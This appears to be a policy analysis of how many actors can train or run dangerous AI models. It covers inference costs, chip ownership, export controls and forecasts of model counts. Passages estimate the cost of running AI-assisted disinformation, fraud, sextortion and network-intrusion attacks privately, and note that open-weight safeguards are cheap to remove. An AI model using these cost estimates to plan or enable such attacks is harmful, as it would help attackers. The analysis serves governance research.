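DeepSeek-V3's 37 billion active parameters take up 37 GB at 8 bits. An H100 can read about 3,350 GB a second, so one chip's bandwidth limits it to around 90 tokens a second. Splitting the model across several chips raises this limit because they read their shares at the same time, although passing results between them reduces the gain. Quantizing the parameters to 4 bits halves the amount to read, which should roughly double the speed. *Kimi K2.5*, quochuydev's notes on an earlier Moonshot model, lists a speedup of about that size.

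Serving many users at once is much more efficient than serving one, because the chips can read the parameters once and use them for many conversations. An H100 with enough conversations to run at half its peak speed can process about 6,700 tokens a second with DeepSeek-V3, over 70 times as many as for a single user. Commercial prices reflect this sharing, so an attacker who runs a model privately to avoid being watched may pay far more per token than a provider's customers.

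People who can tolerate slow output can run a large model without any AI chips. A server's ordinary memory might deliver 400 GB a second, which allows about 11 tokens a second with DeepSeek-V3 at 8 bits. That is very slow for programming, but it adds up to over 900,000 tokens a day. Someone who wanted advice on a laboratory procedure could probably put up with that speed, and would not be included in any count of people with AI chips.

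### Running small attacks on old chips

Before simulating attacks with small open-weight models, Puri, a researcher at RAND, measured how quickly the model size needed for a given benchmark score was falling. He used public leaderboard results for over 5,000 open-weight models, averaging each model's scores on six benchmarks that test reasoning, mathematics, science and instruction-following. For each date, he took the models above a given average score and found the size that a quarter of them fell below. By this measure, the size needed for an average score of 35% fell about tenfold in a year, in data that ended around May 2025.

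Making a model ten times smaller cuts the memory and computation needed to run it by about the same factor. Training compute doesn't necessarily fall as much, because developers often train small models on far more data, or on the outputs of larger models. Puri also warns that developers may have tuned some models to do well on benchmarks without making them more useful.

His simulations cover four kinds of attack. The disinformation campaign is based on a network of 13,000 automated accounts that posted about 65,000 tweets around the Brexit referendum. The email fraud is based on a 2015 case in which the company Ubiquiti lost over $46 million. The other two attacks are blackmail with fake nude images and phone calls in a cloned voice.

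For each attack, Puri listed the text, images and audio an attacker would need to generate and measured how much work each item took on a V100. He ran many simulations, varying the message length, time limit and model size (2 to 30 billion parameters). He then multiplied his upper estimates by ten to allow for work he left out, such as researching the victims. Even with this margin, ten V100s would be enough for any of the attacks. He estimated that they would cost a few thousand dollars second-hand. Their combined peak speed at 16-bit precision is only slightly higher than one H100's.

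The disinformation campaign shows how little compute this is. At the top of Puri's ranges, it consists of 100,000 posts of 100 tokens each, written by a model with 30 billion parameters:

**2 × (3 × 10^10) × 100,000 × 100 = 6 × 10^17 FLOP**

At 10^18 FLOP per dollar, that costs 60 cents, or $6 with the extra factor of ten.

Puri reports that five ordinary uses of AI all need more compute than the attacks, but his published figures only partly support this. Training a recommendation engine takes 10^18 to 10^19 FLOP, which is more than the disinformation campaign needs. Predicting the structures of 559 proteins takes 10^17 to 10^18 FLOP, which overlaps with the upper part of the campaign's range. But transcribing a day of calls at a small call centre, or screening a company's email for fraud, takes at most 10^15 FLOP, which is less than the smallest version of the campaign needs. The policy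 conclusion still holds, because any compute limit low enough to prevent these attacks would also stop a good deal of scientific research.

The simulation assumes that models with fewer than 30 billion parameters are good enough for the attacks, though Puri admits that nobody has fully proved this. He cites an experiment in which a 7-billion-parameter model was more persuasive on political topics than a human control group. But fraud and propaganda are far less harmful than a catastrophe, and they consist of short, separate pieces of text or audio that a small model can produce one at a time. An attack that killed many people would probably involve a long series of difficult steps, where an early mistake could ruin the rest.

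### Attacking a simulated network

Some of the best evidence on harder tasks comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. One of its tests, The Last Ones, simulates a company network of about 20 computers. The model starts with access to the network and has to complete a 32-step attack, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Each attempt can use up to 100 million tokens, including everything the model reads.

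Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack. AISI reported that the model succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed an average of 22 steps, while Claude Opus 4.6, the next best, averaged 16. By July 2026, four closed models had completed the attack, and the most reliable one succeeded in 7 of 10 attempts.

Kimi K3 is an important case because anyone can download it. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint study by UK AISI and the American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), found that the model averaged 17 steps of the attack and completed it once in 10 attempts. GLM-5.2, the best open-weight model a month earlier, averaged 11 steps, and the most capable American models averaged 28.5.

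*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (AISI, July 2026) puts the cost of a 100-million-token attempt at about $85 for Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, $46 for GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for DeepSeek V4-Pro. *Cybersecurity Is Proof of Work* (Crosley, 2026) traces a figure of $12,500 that circulated earlier to a calculation that charged every token at Mythos Preview's output price. The difference probably arises mostly because agents use much of their token budget rereading their own earlier work, and providers charge far less for that than for new text.

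If an attempt with Kimi K3 cost the same as one with GLM-5.2, ten attempts would cost $460. If each attempt independently had a 10% chance of success, an attacker would need 22 attempts, costing about $1,000, to have a 90% chance of succeeding at least once. Renting 18 H100s to run the model privately would add only about $780 for a full day.

A real attack would be harder because the simulated network has no defenders, no penalty for setting off alarms, and a built-in route for the attacker. In a real company, the first failed attempt might alert the security staff, so an attacker couldn't count on 21 more attempts. UK AISI and CAISI conclude that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended business networks once somebody gives it access. In a separate test of 41 tasks on writing attacks against a web browser's software, it never gained full control over what the target runs, which is the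 most serious outcome. The most capable models gained full control in 20 tasks on average.

### How far open-weight models trail the frontier

An actor who wants to run a dangerous model on its own chips usually has to wait until someone releases the weights of one. AISI measures this delay by finding the closed model that performs about as well as a new open-weight model and comparing their release dates. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched the best closed models of four months earlier on 70 short hacking tasks. On The Last Ones, it got as far as a model released almost seven months earlier. AISI therefore puts the delay at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

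Kimi K3 fits this pattern. It averaged 17 steps, close to the 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, which came out about five months earlier. But Kimi K3's failures on the browser test suggest that the lag is longer for some skills an attacker would want.

The lag may also be longer for demanding tasks in general. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, takes the larger gap on The Last Ones as a sign that open-weight models can look strong on narrow tests but generalise less well than closed models. AISI is more cautious because the comparison uses only a few simulated networks, and a model might stall either because it lacks hacking skill or because it loses track of a long plan. AISI also warns against applying its results to other fields. The lag could be quite different for biology, which matters more for mass death.

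Using data up to August 2025, Epoch AI found that a gaming GPU costing under $2,500 could run models that matched the best models of 6 to 12 months earlier on benchmarks. Its earlier estimate of the lag for open-weight models of any size was 5 to 22 months. For example, LG's 32-billion-parameter EXAONE 4.0 scored 74% on a set of graduate-level science questions in July 2025, while OpenAI's o1 had scored 75% when it came out in December 2024. Epoch AI adds that the real lag for small models may be longer, because developers are more likely to optimise them for particular benchmarks.

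At Puri's rate, a model as capable as Kimi K3 would fit on a top gaming GPU by early 2028. Kimi K3 takes up 1.4 TB and the GPU has 32 GB, so an equally capable model would have to be about 44 times smaller, which would take about 20 months if size falls tenfold a year. Epoch AI's lag gives an earlier date, the first half of 2027 at the latest. The later date seems more plausible for long tasks such as network attacks, but it depends on a rate measured on benchmark questions up to 2025 still holding and also applying to much harder work.

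Under both forecasts, the ability to run a model spreads faster than the ability to train one. At the worked example's illustrative rates, a training run that costs $100 million today would still cost $24 million a year from now. Within that year, if the recent lags continued, people could download a model with the same capability and perhaps run it on a single gaming GPU.

Removing a developer's safeguards from an open-weight model usually takes little compute. Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023), in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, also stress that a release is irreversible because nobody can recall the copies. If a developer stopped publishing its models, the lag for future capabilities would lengthen, but actors already able to run the old models could still do so.

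### When inference compute becomes the limit

Some attacks need far more than 100 million tokens. The table shows how much compute various numbers of tokens would require with a model like DeepSeek-V3, assuming the chips run at half their peak speed and process every token in full.

| Use | Tokens | Inference compute (FLOP) | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extended advice on one project | 1 million | 7.4 × 10^16 | $0.07 |
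| One attempt at The Last Ones | 100 million | 7.4 × 10^18 | $7.40 |
| The same attack on 10,000 networks | 1 trillion | 7.4 × 10^22 | $74,000 |
| As much compute as the main training run | 44 trillion | 3.3 × 10^24 | $3.3 million |

Advice on a pathogen belongs near the top of the table. Puri likewise notes that an attacker might need very little compute to design a deadly one. The attacker would need only enough compute to run a suitable model, and more chips would add little. He contrasts this with mass surveillance and swarms of autonomous drones, where the harm grows with the number of people watched or machines controlled. Limits on compute would reduce that harm even if they could not prevent it.

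The compute needed to run agents simultaneously grows with the number of agents. Ten thousand copies of DeepSeek-V3 writing 50 tokens a second each would need 3.7 × 10^16 FLOP per second, or about 75 H100s at half their peak speed. A million copies would need 7,500 H100s, nearly three times as many as the 90-day training run of 10^25 FLOP in the worked example. An actor with a single server could have the same model but would lack the compute to attack on this scale.

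Long reasoning can also use up a budget. In AISI's tests of hacking ability, each doubling of the token budget raised the success rate by roughly the same number of percentage points. If each doubling added five points, raising the success rate by 25 points would take 32 times as many tokens, and an $85 attempt would cost about $2,700. Another 25 points would bring the cost to about $87,000. A richer actor can therefore get more out of the same model, but the price of each further improvement rises steeply.

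Barnett sees one advantage for regulators in this. If a model became dangerous only after an enormous amount of reasoning, the attacker would need a large cluster, which governments could monitor more easily than a few scattered servers. He is more worried about models that can do AI research. Enough copies of such a model could discover better training methods through inference alone, which would reduce the compute needed to train the next dangerous model.

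## Counting who has enough compute, now and as hardware spreads

To count the actors who could train a dangerous model, an analyst has to turn each threshold into a number of chips and a price, then find out who has the chips or the money.

### From FLOP to chips and dollars

The worked example assumed that an H100 runs at half its 16-bit peak speed. DeepSeek achieved about 35%, and Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) uses a range of 20% to 60%, taken from past training runs. A rate of 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second, about 40% of the peak, seems a fair middle value. It gives

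**FLOP per H100-hour = 4 × 10^14 × 3,600 = 1.44 × 10^18**

A run of 10^24 FLOP therefore takes about 694,000 H100-hours. To finish in 90 days (2,160 hours), an actor needs about 320 H100s.

Rental prices are harder to establish. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports that in mid-October 2026 an index of completed rentals stood at $2.74 per H100-hour, while the median advertised price from 34 providers was $3.53. The index is the better guide to the cost of a training run because it gives more weight to large rentals, and large customers probably get discounts. List prices can be higher than the median. Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices* reports that Nebius, which rents out AI chips, raised its on-demand H100 price from $3.85 to $4.50 on 1 October.

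| Threshold | H100-hours | H100s for 90 days | Rent at $2.74 | Rent at $3.53 | Cost of buying the chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 0.7 million | 320 | $1.9 million | $2.5 million | $8–15 million |
| 10^25 FLOP | 7 million | 3,200 | $19 million | $25 million | $77–154 million |
| 10^26 FLOP | 70 million | 32,000 | $190 million | $250 million | $0.8–1.5 billion |

At $2.74 an hour, a dollar buys about 5 × 10^17 FLOP. This is half the 10^18 assumed in the worked example, so all the example's training costs roughly double.

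The last column uses Epoch AI's price of $24,000 to $48,000 for an H100, including its share of the server and networking. For a single run, buying costs several times as much as renting, but the buyer can use the chips again. At a rental price of $2.74 an hour, a $36,000 chip has to run for about 18 months before buying is cheaper than renting, even if electricity is free.

Newer chips do more work per hour, but renting them currently saves little money. A chip from Nvidia's Blackwell generation counts as about 2.5 H100s. The Business Times' *Asia data centres sound out US clients to replace China demand* gives a rental price of $7.19 an hour for the B300, a Blackwell chip, in November 2026. That comes to $2.88 per H100-equivalent, slightly more than the H100 index a month earlier.

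These prices cover one successful run. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) notes that most of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to research and experiments rather than final training runs. A developer with the same split would need over $380 million for a model trained with 10^26 FLOP, though an imitator might need much less.

### Who owns the chips

Five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. Their share had risen from 63% in early 2024.

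Epoch AI's *Methodology* allows a rough estimate of how many chips the remaining 29% represents. The AI developer xAI owned about 550,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, around 3% of all the Nvidia compute sold since 2022, which implies an Nvidia total of about 18 million. The five largest owners have around 60% of that, leaving about 7 million for everyone else. If these 7 million make up the 29%, the world total is around 25 million. The difference between 18 and 25 million would be mostly chips that Google and Amazon designed for their own data centres. These estimates could easily be 20% too high or too low, because the 3% is a rounded number.

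Dividing 7 million by the cluster sizes in the table gives the number of 90-day runs that could take place at the same time outside the five companies:

- about 22,000 runs of 10^24 FLOP
- about 2,200 runs of 10^25 FLOP
- about 220 runs of 10^26 FLOP

The number of owners who could do this is much lower, because some have enough chips for many runs. CoreWeave, the largest of the "neoclouds" (newer companies that specialise in renting out AI chips), had about 852,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, enough for 26 runs of 10^26 FLOP at once. Tesla, with 120,000, could do three.

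The remaining owners are smaller. CoreWeave has cited an outside estimate that it is larger than the next 15 neoclouds in the United States and Europe combined. If so, those 15 have fewer than 57,000 H100-equivalents each on average, and a run of 10^26 FLOP would use more than half of an average company's chips. Epoch AI thinks that neoclouds may own most of the quarter of Nvidia's compute that it cannot assign to an owner, which would be over 2 million H100-equivalents. Both estimates can be right only if many of these chips belong to companies outside the United States and Europe, or to a large number of very small ones. Either way, it seems unlikely that more than a few dozen organisations own 32,000 H100-equivalents.

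Most of these chips are also already in use, so an owner who wanted to train a dangerous model would have to stop serving paying customers or break contracts with them. Many chips are in small groups without the fast connections that large training runs normally use.

A list of compute owners barely captures OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the most capable actors, because they rent nearly all their compute. Epoch AI has estimated how much compute the five leading American developers were using in December 2025, whoever owned it. SpaceXAI is the current name of xAI, which merged with SpaceX.

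| Developer | H100-equivalents in use | 90% interval | 90-day runs of 10^26 FLOP that would fit at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | 54 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | 49 |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | 37 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | 31 |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | 19 |

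The intervals for Google DeepMind and Meta are wide because outsiders don't know how these companies divide their chips between AI research, advertising and other work. The five developers together used about 6 million H100-equivalents, or roughly a quarter of the world total. A count limited to these developers would therefore leave out most of the world's AI compute.

Counting both owners and users, at least ten actors have enough compute for 10^26 FLOP: Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave, Tesla, SpaceXAI, OpenAI and Anthropic. Each owns or uses more than 32,000 H100-equivalents. The minimum is nine if Tesla and SpaceXAI count as one actor because Elon Musk runs both. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* reports that Tencent has a deal to lease 100,000 GPUs from Oracle, which adds at least one Chinese company to the count.

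### Who could afford to rent them

The count by budget is much larger. A run of 10^26 FLOP would cost $190 million, which is less than 1% of the annual revenue of any of the world's 500 largest companies, each of which takes in more than $30 billion a year. Most national governments could also afford it, as could many of the world's 3,000 or so billionaires. Thousands of companies and research institutions could probably afford a run of 10^25 FLOP, at $19 million. Tens of thousands of actors, including many start-ups and wealthy individuals, could probably afford a run of 10^24 FLOP, at $1.9 million.

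These actors couldn't all reach the highest threshold at once. If each of the 500 largest companies rented 32,000 H100s, together they would use 16 million, nearly two-thirds of the world's AI compute. At 10^24 FLOP, the same companies would need only 160,000 in total, less than 1%. Chip supply therefore limits the count at the highest threshold, while money and interest matter more at the lowest.

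Even one large rental can be difficult to arrange. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* described customers rushing to rent GPUs from both large and small cloud companies in the spring of 2026. IT之家's *英伟达披露 GPU 租赁价格上涨* reports that Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, told investors in November that all of Nvidia's chips at these providers were in use. A newcomer who wanted 32,000 H100s for three months would have to outbid existing customers or wait for new data centres. Each large rental would push up the price of the next, so only the first few newcomers would pay close to $2.74 an hour.

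A project of that size would also be conspicuous. CoreWeave's figures imply that an H100 and its supporting equipment draw about 1.5 kilowatts, so 32,000 of them would draw about 47 megawatts, as much as 37,000 average American homes. The 320 chips needed for a 10^24 FLOP run would draw only about half a megawatt, which would not stand out in an ordinary commercial data centre.

### Who has trained such models

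The third way to count is to look at who has already trained a model with more than 10^25 FLOP. Epoch AI's list of these models, which runs to mid-2025, has 33 models from only 12 developers. OpenAI has eight of the models, Google six and Anthropic five. The other developers are Meta, xAI, Mistral, Zhipu, Inflection, Nvidia, ByteDance, Huawei and the Saudi oil company Aramco.

Some of these developers are only just above the line. The highest estimates for Aramco, Huawei and Inflection are between 1.0 and 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, so an error of 10% could remove all three from the count. Many of the other figures could be off by much more. Where developers publish too little information, Epoch AI often estimates compute from benchmark scores, and this method was wrong by an average factor of 2.2 on models with known compute. Epoch AI also found 22 other models that it thinks used less than 10^25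 FLOP but can't confidently exclude.

Only two models on the list have estimates above 10^26 FLOP. xAI's Grok-3 took about 4.6 × 10^26, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 took perhaps 1.5 × 10^26, a figure that Epoch AI labels speculative.

No similar list seems to exist for 10^24 FLOP. Scher and colleagues counted between 50 and 100 models above that level by mid-2025. If developers had trained an average of 2.75 of them each, as in the list for 10^25, there would be between 18 and 36 developers. The true number may be higher because smaller organisations are less likely to train several large models.

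| Threshold | Runs that would fit outside the five largest owners | Organisations that could pay | Developers on record by mid-2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 22,000 | Probably tens of thousands | Perhaps 20 to 40 |
| 10^25 FLOP | 2,200 | Probably thousands | 12 |
| 10^26 FLOP | 220 | At least 500 | 2 |

The record is far below the other two counts because most organisations that could train a large model have no reason to. Training one requires a skilled team, and anyone who only wants to use a good model can pay for access or download one. Microsoft and Amazon own far more chips than Aramco, yet neither has a model on the list. The record therefore gives only a minimum for the number of actors able to train a large model. At 10^26 FLOP, that minimum is well below the likely number, since at least ten companies had enough chips by the end of 2025.

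A reasonable estimate is that between about ten and a couple of hundred actors could now access 10^26 FLOP. The lower end counts companies that already control enough chips, and the upper end assumes that almost every suitable chip not owned by the five largest owners becomes available. At 10^24 FLOP, there would be enough chips and money for thousands of actors, so any lower estimate has to assume that some of them lack the necessary skills or the motive.

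### Training across several sites

The ownership count assumes that a project needs all its chips in one place. Chips are usually kept together because they have to exchange results constantly. In a common method, each group of chips holds a copy of the model and processes different text. After every step, the groups average the parameter changes they calculated.

For a model with 100 billion parameters, these changes take up 200 GB at 16 bits each. A 10-gigabit connection between two cities takes 160 seconds to send them. If each step takes 10 seconds of calculation, the chips are idle 94% of the time. But if each group works alone for 100 steps before averaging, it calculates for 1,000 seconds and then waits for 160, so the chips are idle only 14% of the time. However, the copies drift apart between exchanges, which tends to make the training less effective per FLOP.

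Training across sites makes scattered chips more useful. A company with ten medium-sized data centres could combine them for one run, and a neocloud with too few chips to run a large project alone could supply part of the compute. Training across sites also weakens rules that apply only to large clusters. The treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues would leave clusters of up to 16 H100s unmonitored, and 20 clusters of that size together have enough chips for a run of 10^24 FLOP in 90 days.

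The total amount of computation stays the same or rises slightly, so the project still has to pay for at least as many chip-hours. Each site also needs enough memory for a full copy of the model and the extra numbers that training keeps for each parameter. With the usual methods, this takes about 16 bytes per parameter, or 1.6 TB for the model above. That is the memory of 20 H100s, so volunteers could not simply join in with gaming computers.

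Pooling chips also leaves the limit of 220 runs at 10^26 FLOP unchanged, because that limit depends on the total number of chips. Pooling can even reduce the number of separate actors. Ten owners with 3,200 H100s each could each carry out an independent run of 10^25 FLOP. If they combined their chips for one run of 10^26 FLOP, they would form a single project that all ten had to agree on.

### Export controls

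The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China. Epoch AI's median estimate is that Chinese customers had officially bought about 400,000 H100-equivalents from Nvidia since 2022. It estimates that between 300,000 and 1.6 million more reached mainland China in 2024 and 2025 despite the controls. It does not know how much the two groups of buyers overlap.

Even the low estimate of 300,000 is enough for either nine simultaneous runs of 10^26 FLOP or over 900 of 10^24 FLOP. The high estimate would allow 50 or 5,000. Controls that leak on this scale do little to stop a large Chinese company from reaching any of the three thresholds. They are more likely to affect how many companies can reach them at the same time and how far the leaders can exceed them.

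Tom's Hardware reports that China's total supply in 2026 will be at most 3.5 million AI chips, including about 1 million made abroad, while demand is far above 5 million. The chips differ greatly in speed, so these counts don't convert directly into H100-equivalents.

Prices also reflect the shortage. A B300 rack that sells for about $600,000 internationally reportedly sold for $2.8 million in China in October 2026. If that price is typical, the controls make the hardware 4.7 times as expensive. At the long-run rate of improvement in price-performance, that is equivalent to a delay of about six years for the buyer.

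Restrictions on one group of buyers can make compute cheaper for others. Late in 2026, the American government tightened its rules on advanced chips in South-east Asia and announced limits on Chinese companies' remote use of them. According to The Business Times, data centres in the region then began offering their spare capacity to American customers, and the rental price of a B300 chip fell by 7% in a few weeks. The controls moved some capacity from Chinese companies to other users without reducing the total.

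### How fast compute becomes cheaper and more plentiful

Epoch AI estimates that the leading AI chips become about 1.4 times faster each year, but that their price also rises by a factor of 1.0 to 1.2. FLOP per dollar therefore grows by a factor of about 1.3 a year. The worked example uses an earlier estimate of 1.4 for h. Over three years, the cost of a run falls by a factor of 2.2 at the 1.3 rate and 2.7 at the 1.4 rate, so the choice between them makes little difference.

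Hardware improvements alone reduce the cost of a run slowly. If hardware improves 1.3 times a year, the cost of a 10^26 FLOP run would fall from $190 million to about $86 million in three years. It would take almost nine years to fall to the current cost of a 10^25 FLOP run. Costs fall rapidly in the worked example mainly because of algorithmic efficiency.

But rental prices rose in 2026. The price of renting an H100 increased 35% during the year, according to figures from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz in Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*. Even the six-year-old A100 cost more than in January. The B300's price rose from $4.55 an hour in late 2025 to $7.72 at the end of October 2026. For an actor renting H100s, h was about 0.74 over the year, so the same run cost more even though newer chips were faster.

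Both measurements can be right. The long-run rate compares the purchase prices of different generations of chips, while rents also reflect current demand. Rents will probably fall if supply catches up with demand. But over one or two years, a shortage can outweigh any improvement in the hardware, and assuming that prices fall steadily during a shortage will overestimate how many actors can rent enough compute.

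The number of chips has grown much faster than their price-performance. Nvidia shipped almost three times as much compute in 2025 as in 2024, and OpenAI's supply grew 17-fold in two years. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) draws on a forecast that the world's stock of AI compute will grow 2.25-fold a year, with the number of chips growing 1.35-fold and the efficiency of each chip 1.65-fold.

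At that rate, the stock would grow about 11-fold between the end of 2025 and the end of 2028, raising the limit of 220 runs at 10^26 FLOP to about 2,500. If the five largest owners continued to increase their share as they did in 2024 and 2025, the limit would be closer to 1,650. Either way, the supply of chips would no longer greatly limit how many actors could carry out a run of 10^26 FLOP, and the cost of a run would matter more.

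### Forecasts of the number of models

Kumar and Manning forecast how many models will exceed various thresholds by the end of each year through 2028. They first project the total compute available for AI work, which grows by a median of 4.1 times a year. This rate combines an estimate of 3.4 from the forecast above with one of 6.3 from the past growth of training compute. The lower estimate gets three times the weight. They assume that 40% of the total goes to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028.

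The forecast then divides the training compute among models of different sizes. Between 2017 and 2023, models in each tenfold range of size used about ten times as much compute in total as those in the range below. The largest model usually took 10% to 50% of the year's training compute, and the forecast samples from a slightly wider range, 5% to 50%. A simulation fills each size range with models until the compute runs out, and repeats this 1,000 times.

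| Threshold | Models by end of 2026 | Models by end of 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | 77 (51–119) | 165 (103–306) |
| 10^26 FLOP | 24 (12–38) | 81 (45–148) |
| 10^27 FLOP | 2 (0–5) | 27 (9–56) |

The figures in brackets are 90% intervals. Some simple arithmetic explains why the totals accelerate. If each size range gets ten times as much compute as the one below but its models are ten times as large, every range contains about the same number of models. Kumar and Manning find about 15 new models a year within a factor of ten of the largest. The largest model grows about fourfold a year, or 0.6 orders of magnitude, which adds room for about nine more models above a fixed threshold each year:

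**15 models per order of magnitude × 0.6 orders of magnitude ≈ 9**

The median forecast for 10^25 FLOP follows this pattern closely, with 22 new models in 2025, 32 in 2026, 40 in 2027 and 48 in 2028. The total therefore grows faster than linearly but more slowly than exponentially.

The forecast has had only limited testing. When Kumar and Manning applied their method to the years 2020–2023, every count they checked fell within their 90% intervals. They call this considerable evidence for the forecast, but they had fitted the method to data from the same years. For the end of 2024, they predicted 23 models above 10^25 FLOP, and Epoch AI found 24. This is a better test, although they had already set the size of 2024's largest model to its known value.

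By mid-2025 the count had reached 33, just above the bottom of the forecast interval for the end of that year (32 to 64). There were two models above 10^26 FLOP, and the forecast interval for the end of the year was 3 to 11. Both counts are consistent with the forecast so far. Nobody appears to have published a comparable count for the end of 2025 or for 2026, which may be difficult to produce because leading developers now release fewer details about training.

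Epoch AI's forecast starts from the cost of the largest training cluster. In its median scenario, that cost grows about threefold a year, from $3 billion at the start of 2025 to $200 billion in 2030. With better hardware and slightly longer training runs, the largest run grows 4.6-fold a year. Epoch AI then estimates how many other models will exceed each threshold, based on the sizes of models since 2010 relative to the largest of their time.

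For 10^26 FLOP, Epoch AI forecasts about 30 models by the start of 2027, slightly more than Kumar and Manning's 24. The forecasts diverge after that, with Epoch AI projecting 80 models by 2028 and Kumar and Manning projecting 47 by the end of 2027. Both use Epoch AI's database of notable models, so their early agreement is weaker support than it looks.

Epoch AI also gives two more extreme scenarios. If investment in the largest cluster stalls at $30 billion and only one or two developers keep spending that much, Epoch AI projects 61 models above 10^26 FLOP by 2030. If investment reaches $1 trillion and spreads among many developers, it projects 528.

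To test its method, Epoch AI used data up to 2022 to predict the number of new models in 2024. The predictions were off by an average of five models across four thresholds. With data only up to 2019, the average error was 8.5 models. These tests extended the past trend in training compute directly, so they provide little evidence on whether the assumptions about investment are right.

Both forecasts leave out many smaller models because the database includes only notable ones, which meet criteria such as high cost, wide use or many citations. In May 2025, Epoch AI knew of at least 324 models above 10^23 FLOP, of which only 156 were notable. Models close to the largest of their time nearly always qualify, but a 10^25 FLOP model will be small by the standards of 2028, so the forecast could miss a large share of models that size.

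Estimating the number of actors from these forecasts also requires an assumption about how many models each developer has. At 2.75 models per developer, the ratio in the list from mid-2025, 165 models above 10^25 FLOP would come from 60 developers, with a 90% interval of about 37 to 111. The ratio will probably rise, because the count of models is cumulative and established companies keep adding to it. If the ratio doubled, there would be only 30 developers. Epoch AI names the number of developers as a priority for future forecasts.

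Neither forecast allows for algorithmic progress, which may let other developers match these models with runs too small to be counted.

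## Choosing a rate of algorithmic progress

The cost formula depends on a, the yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency. The worked example used 3 for illustration, but published central estimates run from about 3 to 60. The estimates differ partly because researchers have measured two different kinds of progress and given both the same name.

### Catching up and moving the frontier

Catch-up progress is the factor by which the training compute needed to match an existing capability falls each year. If a developer first reaches some capability with 10^26 FLOP, and a year later the model that matches it with the least compute uses 10^25 FLOP, catch-up progress for that year is 10. Anyone who knows the models' release dates, test scores and training compute can calculate it.

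Progress at the frontier is the improvement in the most capable models that comes from better methods rather than extra compute. It is harder to measure because a researcher who wanted to know how much methods have improved since 2020 would need to know how good a model developers could have trained in 2020 with the chips of 2026.

Catching up is probably easier than leading. A follower knows that the capability is possible, may know roughly how the leader achieved it, and can sometimes train on the leader's outputs.

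Frontier progress and growth in compute together determine when the first developer reaches a dangerous capability. After that, catch-up progress determines how fast the compute threshold falls for everyone else. Using a frontier rate for this second stage would probably undercount the actors.

### The older estimate of 3

Anson Ho of Epoch AI and his co-authors produced the figure of 3 in 2024. They collected language models from 2012 to 2023 and fitted a statistical model that related how well each one predicted text to its size, its training data and its date. The compute needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months, which works out at

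**2^(12/8) ≈ 2.8 times less compute each year**

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) gives the study's total gain as 22,000-fold.

The study covers only pre-training, the main stage of training, in which a model learns to predict large amounts of text. It therefore excludes improvements in later stages, such as methods that teach a model to reason at length before answering.

The study also assumes that all developers had equally good methods at any given date. Ho called this clearly false in Epoch AI's newsletter in February 2026. He reported the researcher Parker Whitfill's argument that the assumption could bias the result in either direction, and that progress might have been up to nine times slower than the study found. With updated data, the study's 95% interval runs from 1.5 to 64.

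Policy documents still rely on work from this period. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a rate of 2 to 6, which it attributes to a 2024 study. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* collects three estimates between about 3 and 4 and presents their agreement as encouraging, but they don't all measure the same thing. One is Epoch AI's eight-month halving time, and another is Dario Amodei's 2025 guess of 4, which presumably reflects what a leading developer's own researchers achieve. The third is based on falling prices for running models, adjusted for cheaper hardware.

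### Putting models on a common scale

A benchmark that distinguished between the models of 2023 may be too easy to show how much better the models of 2025 are. To get around this, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain et al., 2025) combines 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. It gives each model a capability number and each benchmark a difficulty number, chosen to reproduce the scores as closely as possible. On the resulting scale, GPT-4 is at 1.60 and GPT-5 is at 2.65.

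They then assume that capability depends on compute in a simple way:

**capability = k × ln(training compute) + b**

Here ln is the natural logarithm, k measures how strongly capability responds to compute, and b represents the quality of the developer's algorithms and data. To estimate k, Ho and colleagues needed families of models that one developer had trained in the same way with different amounts of compute. Only three families had enough data. All three were from Meta's Llama series and had four models each. Their average k was 0.168.

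With that value, they calculated b for the leading models and found that it rose by 0.297 a year. Achieving the same improvement through compute alone would have taken

**e^(0.297 / 0.168) ≈ 6 times as much compute each year**

The result is very sensitive to k. The Llama 2 models alone give a rate of 4, the original Llama models give 5, and the Llama 3.1 models give 20. With statistical error included, the range is 1 to 50. Ho and colleagues are suspicious of the Llama 3.1 figure but have no strong reason to leave it out.

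Other reasonable choices also change the estimated rate. Estimating k from every model with a compute figure lowered the rate to 2.7, while a regression that fitted compute and release date together raised it to 20. Compute and methods improved at the same time, so it is hard to separate their contributions statistically.

The rate of 6 mainly measures frontier progress. It is based on the most capable models of each period, excluding those that Ho and colleagues classed as distilled. They also tracked the models with the best algorithms and data for their time, regardless of capability, and found a central rate of 9, with estimates from 3 to 40.

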